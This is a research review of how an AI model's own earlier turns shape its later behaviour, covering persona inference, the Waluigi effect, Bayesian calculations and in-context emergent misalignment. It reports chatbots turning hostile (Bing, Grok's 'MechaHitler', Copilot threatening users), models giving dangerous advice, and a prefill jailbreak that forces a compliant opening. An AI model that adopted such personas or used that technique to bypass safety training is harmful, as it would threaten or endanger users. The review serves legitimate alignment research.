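After training on about 6,000 conversations, the model solved 82.5% of the piecemeal problems. It scored 89.3% with the false solution in the assistant's turn and 88.3% with the false hint. The model had not simply learned to ignore its own turns, since it also scored 82.5% on a test where the final answer depended on a random number that appeared only in one of its earlier replies.

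These figures are weak evidence about thinking models, because Lin and colleagues switched thinking off. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), a November study with a similar design, has the same limitation. GPT-4o-mini, an older model without extended reasoning, solved 69% of 48 problems given piece by piece when its earlier replies were in context, and 90% when they were not. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them. With its replies in context, it tended to keep asking for more information even after the user had supplied everything. Asking had been right in the earlier turns, so a model can also carry over good behaviour when it no longer makes sense.

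### Reconciling the results

| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | On | On | Off |
| Wrong material | Bare totals | Full written solutions | A short claim with a number |
| Where it appeared | Assistant's turns | User's message | Assistant's turn |
| Next task | Next step of the sum | Same problem | Same problem |
| Earlier hidden reasoning | Deleted | Deleted | None |
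| Effect on accuracy | Little or none | Usually a loss, small in the strongest models | Large loss |

The result from Lin and colleagues is consistent with the running-sum result, in which Qwen3 models with thinking off also got worse. The other two results conflict with each other.

Both teams deleted earlier reasoning, so deletion can't explain why their results differ. If deletion protected the models in the running sum, as Sinha and colleagues suggested, it isn't enough when a full solution remains, because a full solution, unlike a bare total, contains a method to follow. The puzzle results support this explanation, since the new solutions resembled the drafts in structure. But the comparison is indirect, because nobody seems to have given the same thinking model the same wrong answer both with and without the working.

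There is some evidence that keeping earlier reasoning can make later answers worse. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) compared the answers of three Qwen models with and without the computation from earlier problems. When the first answer in a session was correct, accuracy on later problems was almost the same with the earlier computation (93.4%) as without it (94.0%). When the first answer was wrong, accuracy was 60.4% with the earlier computation and 80.1% without it. The later problems were new, so the models were not just repeating an old answer. However, the sessions that began with a wrong answer probably contained harder problems, since accuracy was lower in them even without the earlier computation. Earlier computation may do more harm on hard problems whether or not it was correct.

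Wrong reasoning in the context doesn't always mislead a model. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reached the right answer after researchers had corrupted their reasoning. Some models, especially the larger ones, still did so when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, so in those cases they can't have ignored that reasoning and started again.

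Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma3, an ordinary model, to reason step by step. When they deleted its earlier reasoning, it soon stopped writing any, apparently because it was imitating the bare answers in its history, so they had to leave the reasoning in. Their thinking and ordinary models therefore differed both in training and in what the history contained, and either difference could explain why only the thinking models were unaffected.

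Sinha and colleagues' other explanation was reinforcement learning. Small amounts of additional reinforcement learning have helped only a little. Rewarding GPT-OSS-20B for correct final answers raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft by 2 to 5 points. Lin and colleagues found that similar training raised Qwen3-8B's score on mathematics problems presented piecemeal from 65.9% to 74.8%, but did not improve its average on other kinds of task. Developers use much more reinforcement learning to train thinking models, so these small gains are weak evidence against the explanation.

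The difference between the tasks seems the most promising explanation. A thinking model could redo the running sum without its old totals, whereas the draft experiment's prompt instructed the model to study a wrong solution to the problem it had to solve. Thinking may protect a model mainly when the model can ignore its earlier answers. GPT-OSS-20B partly recovered without the checking instruction, which fits this explanation, although a wrong draft still did some harm.

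To test whether thinking models become more error-prone in general, researchers could put full wrong solutions in a model's own earlier turns and then give it an unrelated problem, using correct solutions as the control. They could run each version both with and without the earlier reasoning. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the best current models. The strongest models in the draft experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025. Şenol's work and the work on carried-over computation are newer but used weaker models. The closest recent evidence is the grid-filling experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in which hiding an earlier mistake made the models do worse. Earlier turns may matter less in ordinary chats than these tests suggest. Huang and colleagues studied three open reasoning models and one stronger model, and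 found that replacing all earlier assistant turns with one-sentence summaries often left answer quality unchanged.

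## Why might earlier behaviour change which character the model plays?

Sinha and colleagues compared the falling accuracy in their running-sum test to a change of personality. The comparison draws on a theory that language models predict text partly by working out what kind of speaker produced it. On this theory, a model's own earlier turns in a chat are evidence about that speaker. A few careless or hostile answers would make a careless or hostile speaker look more likely, and the next answer would tend to match.

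### Guessing who is speaking

A text is easier to continue if you can tell who wrote it. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist describes giving 143 words of an article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model named Lee as the author, although the article was newer than the model. It imitated him poorly when it tried to continue the article, so a model can identify a writer without being able to reproduce their style.

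Andreas (2022) surveyed the evidence in *Language Models as Agent Models* and concluded that a model can infer properties of the agent who probably produced a text, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then affect what the model writes.

A writer known as janus made a broader claim in the essay *Simulators*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Earlier theorists had discussed designs for advanced AI, such as an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that GPT models fitted none of these designs and were instead simulators, which could produce the words of many characters without being any of them. A model can write both sides of an argument between a liar and a judge, and it has no more reason to adopt the liar's aims than the judge's. Marks and colleagues name Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) as predecessors of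 their own account.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the word "simulate". *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) argues that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, partly because literal simulation raises difficult conceptual questions. The argument about earlier turns works on either view because it requires only that the model's predictions depend on who seems to be speaking.

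In text by people, earlier behaviour is good evidence about the speaker, because people's traits last. Someone who was rude in their last three forum posts will probably be rude in the fourth. A chat transcript looks similar, but a lapse in it, like the wrong total in the invoice example, may just be due to chance in sampling. If the model infers from the error that the speaker is careless, as would be reasonable with a human bookkeeper, it could make carelessness a lasting trait, because it also writes the speaker's next line.

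### Bayes' rule and the fifth bad turn

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let *A* be the assistant persona, *O* some off-persona character, and *e* a turn in the transcript. In odds form, the rule is

P(O | e) / P(A | e) = P(O) / P(A) × P(e | O) / P(e | A)

The odds of *O* over *A* after the turn equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that turn is under *O* than under *A*.

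Suppose the odds start at 1 to 999 for the off-persona character, and each bad turn is five times likelier from that character than from the assistant. If each turn counts as separate evidence, the odds change like this:

| Bad turns so far | Odds of *O* to *A* | Probability of *O* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 : 999 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 : 999 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 : 999 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 625 : 999 | 38.5% |
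| 5 | 3,125 : 999 | 75.8% |

The odds rise above 1:1 at the fifth bad turn. Each bad turn multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the probability barely changes over the first two turns and rises a lot over the last two. An experiment that plants a single lapse could therefore find almost no effect, even if five lapses would have a large one.

These numbers are only an illustration, though researchers have fitted a Bayesian model to the behaviour of some real models. The table probably exaggerates the effect of repeated lapses, because they are rarely independent evidence. Once the chatbot in the invoice example has invented a discount, even a fairly decent speaker might defend the invention out of embarrassment, so the defence is weaker evidence of bad character than it would be on its own.

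A new belief about the character also changes behaviour only as far as the two characters behave differently. The chance that the next turn is bad is

P(O | history) × b_O + P(A | history) × b_A

where b_O and b_A are how often each character produces a bad turn. If the assistant lapses in 1% of turns, a character with a likelihood ratio of five lapses in 5%. Even complete certainty that this character is speaking would raise the chance of a bad turn only from 1% to 5%.

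A dramatic collapse needs a much worse character. If *O* misbehaves in 60% of turns, each lapse multiplies the odds that the model is playing *O* by 60. After the second lapse, *O* is more likely than not, and the chance that the next turn is also bad is about 47%. But post-training has presumably made such a character much less probable at the outset than the 1 in 1,000 assumed here.

### The Waluigi effect

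Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that bad turns pull a model towards a bad character much more strongly than good turns pull it back. The name comes from Nintendo's Waluigi, a villainous counterpart to the hero Luigi. In the post, a "luigi" is the well-behaved character that developers want, and a "waluigi" is a character with the opposite traits who may be pretending to be the luigi.

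Nardo gives the example of a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt establishes that he hates croissants. Bob might sincerely hate them, or he might be a secret croissant lover in a story about a breakfast tyranny, since a strict rule is often a sign that somebody wants to break it. Nardo adds that a full description of a character makes its opposite easy to specify, because each trait only has to be reversed, and that stories commonly pair a hero with an opposite.

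A character who sincerely hates croissants would never praise them, so one line of praise rules him out. Condemning croissants doesn't rule out a character who secretly loves them, because he would condemn them too. Nardo concluded that a model could collapse into the waluigi (here, the secret lover) at any point but could not switch back as easily, so a long enough conversation would end with the model playing the waluigi.

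The argument depends on how much evidence a good turn provides. Suppose again that a bad turn multiplies the odds of the bad character by 5, and that a good turn multiplies them by some number *g* below 1. The number of good turns needed to cancel one bad turn is

n = ln(5) / ln(1/g)

rounded up. If a good turn is 0.95 times as likely from the bad character as from the assistant, cancelling one bad turn takes 32 good ones. If it is 0.5 times as likely, it takes 3. Nardo's post contains no measurement of this ratio, so the argument can't tell us whether lapses are nearly permanent or fade within a few turns.

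Readers made much the same point in the comments. One proposed a luigi who always writes "A" and a waluigi who writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. If the two characters are equally likely at the start, each "A" doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. The chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches 50% as the conversation gets longer, but never exceeds it.

Nardo conceded that the mathematics might be right, but replied that training had probably eliminated characters who misbehave half the time. The remaining waluigis would behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggered them. For these, *g* is very close to 1 before the trigger, so good behaviour is almost no evidence against them.

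Another reader defended the original conclusion on the grounds that a model's context is limited. If it holds only the last ten turns, the odds against the waluigi can double at most ten times. The probability of the waluigi then never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a "B" will turn up eventually. This is true, but with these numbers it would take around 2,000 turns on average, and modern contexts hold far more than ten. If the waluigi's chance of giving a good turn is 0.5, a hundred good turns would shift the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. If it is 0.95, the factor is only about 170, so the context limit matters mainly when good turns are weak evidence. Nardo later wrote that collapse was not inevitable and that the post had been too dramatic on this point.

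A fixed character can't be both very bad and very hard to rule out, which makes the argument less alarming. If every turn is either good or bad, ratios of 5 and 0.95 together imply that the bad character misbehaves in about 6% of turns and the assistant in about 1%. This character is hard to rule out because it behaves well nearly all the time. If the second ratio is 0.5 instead, the figures are about 56% and 11%. That character is much worse, but a few good turns would make it unlikely.

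Suppose the waluigi drops the pretence at its first lapse and misbehaves from then on. The conversation then stays bad because the model keeps writing that character's lines. But a good turn after the lapse would be strong evidence against the waluigi, who would be very unlikely to write one. The sincere luigi would not have lapsed at all, so the best remaining explanation might be a decent assistant who made a mistake and corrected it. If this is right, a researcher should be able to undo much of the damage by inserting a single good turn after a lapse.

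Nardo's main evidence was a collection of examples in which the Bing chatbot turned rude or rebellious and never became polite again. This is weak support because the collection was of Bing behaving badly, and users had much less reason to post a conversation in which it gave an awkward reply and then apologised.

### The void

The calculations so far treat the assistant as one definite character, but it was much less defined when developers first built chat assistants. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that they had created the character from a description with very little detail, and that models filled in the rest partly from what people wrote about chatbots. Understanding AI compares the model to an actor hired in mid-2022 to play a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant", who would not know whether to sound robotic, sarcastic or warm.

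Earlier turns matter more when the character is vaguely described. Suppose the description fits ten kinds of assistant equally well, one of which is a flatterer. If the flatterer is five times as likely as each of the others to give the first answer, that answer raises the flatterer's probability from 10% to about 36%. In the earlier table, one turn with the same likelihood ratio raised the villain's probability only from 0.1% to 0.5%. Earlier turns should therefore determine which kind of assistant the model plays much more easily than they replace the assistant with a villain.

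The Grok account on X may be an extreme case of context shaping the character a model plays. Understanding AI recounts that, early one day in July 2025, the account praised Hitler when users baited it and condemned him when they followed up. The praise drew the most attention, and Grok had access to a live feed of posts about itself. After it told one user that it preferred the name "MechaHitler" to an alternative, it started using the name in other conversations.

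Other people's posts were feeding the Grok account on X its own earlier statements. But xAI, the company behind Grok, had also instructed the account not to be afraid of offending people, and users were deliberately provoking it. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way, but this doesn't show that the feedback caused the change, because xAI said the faulty update was specific to the X account.

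Developers have since described their assistants in more detail. Anthropic trains Claude on a long account of its character and published a new version of that account in January 2026. But Anthropic writes that the people who shape the assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality also depends on countless associations in the training data.

There are signs that the character is now less empty. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored frontier models on 144 traits and found that all of them came across as systematic, methodical and analytical, and that they suppressed some of the same traits, including sycophancy. However, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports an impression that personas have become less coherent as models have become more capable. These could both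 be right, because models from different companies can have similar average traits while each one varies a good deal from chat to chat.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine these ideas in the persona selection model. On this account, post-training is evidence about which of the model's many characters the assistant is. If developers reward a patient answer, characters who would have given it become more probable. After post-training, the model still has a range of possible assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

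This account helps explain a common way to bypass safety training, in which an attacker gets the model to open its answer with words such as "Sure, here's instructions". According to Marks and colleagues, the model infers from a compliant opening that the assistant is most likely complying, so it writes a compliant continuation. Some attackers produce the opening with a nonsense string found by automated search, while others write it themselves as a prefill.

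In this case, a few words in the assistant's turn clearly change what follows, but they may not change the model's view of the assistant. A sentence that begins "Sure, here's" rarely ends in a refusal, whoever is speaking, and a model could learn this without representing any character. The compliance would show a change of character only if it carried over to a later request on a different subject.

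Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompts filled with invented examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

Another of their examples helps show when a mistake should count as evidence about the character. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may want the character to seem ignorant, or may not know the right temperature. In the same way, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be portraying a competent assistant as well as it can.

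A model that can't count the letters also can't detect that the earlier count was wrong, so the mistake gives it no reason to infer carelessness. If the persona account is right, mistakes that a model can recognise should therefore do more damage than mistakes it can't. This might partly explain why planted errors in the running sum still hurt larger models' performance, since these models are presumably better at recognising them.

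### Why requested role-play should matter less

The clearest prediction about role-play comes from a result about training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models sometimes began to express a desire to harm people. This broad change did not occur when the researchers kept the same code but made the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Changing the requests in this way is called inoculation prompting.

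Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the code implies about its author. A programmer who slips a security hole into a customer's program unasked may well be malicious, while one who adds it on request is following instructions. They compare this to praising a child: praise for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praise for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act.

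An assistant turn is evidence about which character the model is playing, and the strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely one character is to write the turn than another. Suppose a turn contains a violent threat. If nobody asked for one, the assistant persona might write it once in 10,000 turns and a hostile character once in 20, which gives a ratio of 500. If the user asked for a villain's speech, both might write it nine times in ten, so the ratio is 1 and the same threat is no evidence about who is speaking. Role-play done on request should therefore change a model's later behaviour less than an unprompted lapse does.

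A user's request can account for off-persona output only if a good assistant would grant that request. If a user asks for help with poisoning someone and the model gives it, the request makes little difference to what the answer implies about the character the model is playing, because the assistant persona would have refused.

Understanding AI describes an intermediate case from February 2024, in which users told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and disliked having to worship it. Copilot often adopted the name and declared itself the user's master. It threatened one user who pushed back with "pain, torture, and death". The prompt implied a tyrannical AI, so a cooperative assistant might have played along with the name. The threats are stronger evidence of a hostile character because nobody had asked for them.

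Researchers could test the prediction with four edited histories. In two, the user asks for a villain's speech, and in the other two, the user asks something ordinary. Within each pair, the assistant makes a threat in one history and gives a harmless reply in the other. The model then answers the same unrelated question in all four. The persona account predicts that the threat will change this answer less when the user had asked for the speech. The harmless replies are necessary because a request for a villain's speech could affect the model by itself.

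If the threat had the same effect whether or not the user had requested it, that would be evidence against the persona account. A smaller effect after a request would be weaker evidence for the account, because the model might simply have learned from the transcript that villainous speeches follow requests for them. It would then return to normal on the next question without having inferred anything about the speaker.

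### Objections

One objection is that post-training may have made the assistant persona so probable that ordinary lapses can't displace it. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) write in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that post-training selects a stable, prosocial assistant. They worry that one good default character is not enough for giving good advice.

Long role-plays provide some evidence for this view. *Persistent Personas?* studied seven models and found that they kept to their assigned personas less and less as a dialogue went on, and that their answers became more like those of models with no assigned persona. Under the simplest Bayesian account, the assigned role should instead have grown stronger, because every turn in that role would be further evidence for it. The result is less surprising if requested role-play is weak evidence about the speaker. The models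 may also have followed their instructions less closely as the conversation grew, which would have the same effect without any inference about character.

A very strong starting belief delays the change less than one might expect. If the starting odds were 1 to a billion instead of 1 to 999, with the same likelihood ratio of five, they would pass 1 to 1 after 13 bad turns instead of 5. But a model with such a stable character would seldom produce 13 bad turns on its own. Researchers can write those turns into the history, so self-conditioning could be easy to show in experiments but rare in ordinary use.

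Post-training could also change what the model infers from a lapse. If it was trained on many conversations in which the assistant makes a mistake and then carries on sensibly, a mistake is no longer a sign that a different character is speaking. This may partly explain why models became better at ignoring planted errors after Nam and colleagues trained them on conversations containing such errors.

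Reinforcement learning might also turn a predictor into a system that mainly pursues success. Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have mastered chess and Go with no human characters to imitate. Such a system would treat an earlier mistake as a problem to fix rather than as evidence of what sort of speaker would have made it. The thinking models that ignored a hundred wrong totals fit this description, but those that followed the structure of a failed draft, even after judging it wrong, fit it less well.

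Marks and colleagues reply that a model can already represent people with goals, that this ability is useful for goal-directed behaviour, and that training tends to reuse existing mechanisms. Their intuitive judgement is that the persona account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect that much more post-training could weaken the account.

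One experiment shows that a post-trained model does more than predict whoever is speaking. Researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The user was reporting the coin flip, so pure prediction would not explain why the post-trained model favoured the result that the assistant preferred.

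Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. They discuss the possibility that the model follows the logic of a story in which the assistant is a character. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, the main character starts out decent and becomes corrupt. If the model were following a story like that, a hundred good turns would be little reassurance, since they might come before the assistant's corruption. This resembles Nardo's argument, except that the assistant would not have to be hiding anything during the good turns.

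A conversation can also go wrong without a new character taking over. Marks and colleagues cite the finding that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times can eventually start producing text that resembles its raw training data. They interpret this as the assistant character breaking down, so that the model goes back to continuing text without playing any particular character.

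The persona account can also explain some opposite results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, so if training on insecure code had left the models well-meaning but sloppy, the account could have explained that too. Bayes' rule limits this flexibility somewhat. Malicious programmers are rare, but they are much more likely than honest ones to insert a vulnerability deliberately, so such code should raise the probability of malice. The size of the increase depends on likelihood ratios, which researchers would have to estimate before seeing the result.

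## Is the model inferring a character or copying a pattern?

A chatbot that has got three sums wrong may get a fourth wrong because it is copying the pattern in its context, or because it has inferred that a careless speaker is writing the assistant's turns. Copying would lead to more wrong sums, whereas inference would also lead to wrong dates and names when the user asks for those, because someone who is careless with sums is probably careless with other facts too.

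Inferring a character and copying a pattern are harder to tell apart in practice, because a model can copy at several levels. It might repeat a particular word, reuse the layout of its earlier answers, or follow a general rule such as "give reckless advice". A rule that general would also affect its answers on other subjects, which makes following the rule hard to distinguish from playing a reckless character. The best tests therefore use questions that have very little in common with the earlier turns.

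Most results on mistakes so far look more like copying, but a wrong counter or a wrong multiple-choice answer reveals little about character. Experiments on personality traits and dangerous advice are a fairer test of whether the model is inferring one.

### An equation for the switch

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model takes on a trait as examples of it accumulate. They used 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it.

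The researchers filled the context with up to 128 of these questions, formatted as a chat in which the assistant always answered as someone with the trait would. They then asked a new question from the same set and recorded the probability of an answer that matched the trait. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The answer that matches the trait is yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model can't do well by repeating whichever word is more common in its history. It has to connect the statements with the trait somehow.

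Bigelow and colleagues varied a second influence, activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers took the average activations for answers that matched the trait, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This pushes the model towards the trait, or away from it if the multiple is negative.

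Their equation for the log odds of the trait, given *N* examples, is

log odds = b + a·m + γN¹⁻ᵅ

The first term, *b*, is the prior, the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is well below zero for a trait that post-training has suppressed. In the second term, *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is how much one unit of it shifts the log odds. The third term is the evidence from the examples, where γ sets how much the examples count and α sets how quickly the amount added by each further example shrinks. If α is 0, each example adds the same amount, as each bad turn did in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before.

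Bigelow and colleagues added this discount, which Bayes' rule does not require, because earlier studies had found that a model's predictions improve with the number of examples according to a power law, more slowly than they would if the evidence simply added up. The discount makes some sense for lapses in a chat, because they are rarely independent evidence about the speaker.

The discount makes a large difference. The earlier calculation started with odds of 1 to 999 for an off-persona character, and each bad turn multiplied them by five. In the new notation, b = ln(1/999) = −6.91 and γ = ln(5) = 1.61. Without steering, the odds are even when

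N = (6.91 / 1.61)^(1/(1−α)) = 4.3^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0 this is 4.3, so it takes five bad turns to cross the threshold. With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and 4.3 squared is about 18.5, so it takes 19 bad turns.

| Probability of the off-persona character | Bad turns needed if α = 0 | Bad turns needed if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4% | 2 | 4 |
| 11.1% | 3 | 9 |
| 38.5% | 4 | 16 |
| 75.8% | 5 | 25 |

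The discount also changes an earlier conclusion by making the starting odds matter more. Without it, lowering those odds from 1 in 999 to 1 in a billion raised the number of bad turns needed only from 5 to 13. With α = 0.5, a value used only for illustration, the number rises from 19 to 166. If real models discount evidence like this, a firmly established assistant persona protects much better than simple accumulation suggests.

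Steering can remove much of that protection. A push that multiplies the starting odds by 25 reduces the number from 19 to 6.

The probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), where *l* is the log odds, which gives an S-shaped curve. As in the earlier calculation, the probability barely moves at first and then rises so fast that it looks like a sudden switch.

The models behaved much as the equation predicts. Their answers followed S-shaped curves, and steering towards a trait reduced the number of examples needed. To test the fit, the researchers estimated *a*, *b*, γ and α from the results at some steering strengths, then predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged across the five traits, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also gave 0.98 and took on the traits after only a few examples.

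### Why the fit doesn't exclude copying

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence that the model infers a character than it sounds, because the experiment never measured that inference separately. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a matching answer equals the model's degree of belief in the trait. The test question always concerned the same trait as the examples, so a model that had only learned to agree with callous statements would also have given matching answers.

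The same equation fits a task with no character in it. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news to label as positive, neutral or negative, and switched the meanings of the labels in the examples so that the model had to learn the new ones from context. It needed many more examples than it did for the personality traits, but the correlation was still 0.96. The equation seems to describe how quickly a model picks up a pattern, whether or not the pattern belongs to a person.

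The S-shaped curve isn't very surprising, because any process that smoothly raises the log odds from far below zero to far above it will produce one. A model would show the same curve if its tendency to copy grew with the number of examples and post-training opposed that tendency. The held-out points also involved the same traits as the fitted ones and differed only in steering strength, so predicting them was much easier than predicting behaviour in a new situation.

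The steering result is a little more specific because it shows that the trait has a direction in the model's activations. But the researchers derived that direction from answers to the same kind of yes-or-no question, so it could represent a psychopathic character or just a tendency to give the psychopathic answer on this questionnaire.

This matters only if we want to know whether a psychopathic answer to a questionnaire would change the model's advice about money. It isn't a problem for the paper's main purpose of predicting when behaviour will switch.

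### Answers to nonsense questions

Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a character can carry over without any behaviour to copy. They asked models meaningless questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and allowed only yes-or-no answers.

In the first stage, a prompt told the model to act either as an aligned assistant or as one that gives dangerous advice in one area, such as medicine, finance or sport. The model answered a question in that area and then a yes-or-no nonsense question, and the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured yes over no on the second. The two personas favoured different answers to some nonsense questions, so those answers partly indicated which persona had given them.

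The researchers then picked the questions that best separated the two personas. For each question, they chose the answer that the dangerous persona was more likely to give than the aligned one, and put the questions and answers into a new conversation. This conversation contained no persona prompt and no dangerous advice. For comparison, they made versions with the same questions in the same order, but with either answers typical of the aligned persona or random answers.

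Finally, Feng and Radmard tested safety by measuring the probability the model assigned to sets of safe and unsafe answers that the two personas had written earlier, rather than having it write new advice. In most cases, unsafe advice was more probable after nonsense answers from the dangerous persona than after random answers. In Mistral Small 24B this held for every safety category, and answers from one category also affected the others. The probability of advice about sport changed the most.

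Copying explains this poorly, because the history contains nothing harmful and repeating yes and no can't produce a dangerous medical recommendation. The questions can't explain it either, since they were the same in every version.

It is less clear how closely this resembles a judgement of character. No human reader could guess from an opinion on whistling teaspoons that someone gives bad medical advice. The answers may act more as a distinctive trace of the model's internal state, partly restoring that state when the model processes them again. That would still be statistical inference, but not the ordinary kind, such as expecting a rude person to keep being rude.

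The effect was also uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, the histories barely changed the model's financial advice. Even the history built from financial advice affected the other categories more than finance. Only the history built from medical advice reliably shifted every category.

Another result is hard to explain on the persona account. When the researchers removed the persona prompt before collecting the nonsense answers, but kept the dangerous advice in the context, the effect on Mistral reversed. The resulting answers made unsafe advice less probable than random answers did. If unrequested lapses are stronger evidence of a bad character, as the persona account holds, removing the prompt should have strengthened the effect.

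Feng and Radmard suggest that the model may have become defensive after finding unexplained dangerous advice in its own turns, and that the nonsense answers then carried this defensive persona. This is possible, since a decent assistant might well be on guard after such a lapse. But a theory that can explain both directions after the fact needs a way to predict which one will occur.

These results show that innocuous answers can convey information about a persona, but not that they do so in ordinary chats. The researchers amplified the effect by selecting the most revealing questions. Small changes in the probability of prepared answers also may not change what a model writes. The researchers acknowledge that a test using free text instead of selected yes-or-no answers would be more realistic.

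### Facts about a famous person

The change was much more visible when Berczi, Kim and colleagues used biographical facts in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026). They filled a model's context with questions and first-person answers that were true of Adolf Hitler but harmless on their own. One answer gives a birthplace in Austria near the German border, and others concern music and daily habits.

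When asked for details such as its name and its parents' names, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time with about 6 facts and nearly always with 15. The researchers also asked five questions with no direct link to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Another model graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the average fell from about 92 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, including many about daily life and science, the average fell only from 91 to 74.

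The model could not have copied its hostile answers from the context, because nothing there was hostile or political. It must have recognised whose biography this was and used what it knew about that person. Three of the other sets of facts support this reading. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused almost no change, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a broad change requires a coherent character that the model already knows well from its training data.

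This is the clearest evidence that a few turns can make a model adopt a whole character, but the test was very different from an ordinary lapse. Six wrong sums could come from almost anybody, so they don't identify a particular person the way six facts about Hitler do. The five questions also asked the model about its wishes and opinions, where a new identity would make the most difference.

A model can also learn when to use the character. The researchers mixed Hitler facts with ordinary AI answers and put a special marker around only the Hitler facts. Llama then nearly always answered as Hitler when a later question had the marker, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. When the researchers moved the marker to the ordinary answers, the results reversed. The model seems to have both inferred a character and learned a pattern, because it had to recognise Hitler from the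 facts and notice which marker went with him.

In another experiment, the layout of the context seemed to affect the model more than its content. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and gave it answers from an ordinary AI, such as one explaining that it has no body and so wears no glasses. Early in training, four or eight of these answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, although each was evidence that it was not Hitler. Larger numbers made it less likely to do so. They think the question-and-answer layout initially had this effect because it resembled the training examples.

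A model may completely change its voice without changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether it represents a statement as true. They put up to 32 biographical facts about a historical figure in Llama 3.3 70B's context and tested false statements that the figure would have accepted. For Charles Darwin, one of these was that light travels through a substance called the ether.

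The model talked like the historical figures, but by this measure it still mostly represented their mistaken beliefs as false. However, the probe scored false statements that the figure would have believed somewhat higher than false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Neutral facts, and facts shuffled together from several people, did not produce this difference.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If the probes do track truth, the result suggests that a model can infer who is speaking without changing what it represents as true. If the same holds for a careless character, the model might still represent the correct total while writing a wrong one.

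### Dangerous advice in the assistant's turns

Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly hostile, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples in the context can also cause this, without further training. They described the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmful text itself causes the change or whether the effect depends on how the text appears in the context. They took eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports and presented the same words in several ways. They then asked 64 questions on other topics and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

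In one version, the advice appeared as sample prompts and responses, followed by the new question and a blank space for the response. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of questions after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as document excerpts, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%.

The change spread beyond money and sport. The samples still led to misaligned answers 29% to 31% of the time on 35 questions unrelated to those subjects or to medicine, crime or physical danger. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to break off all contact with friends and family at home.

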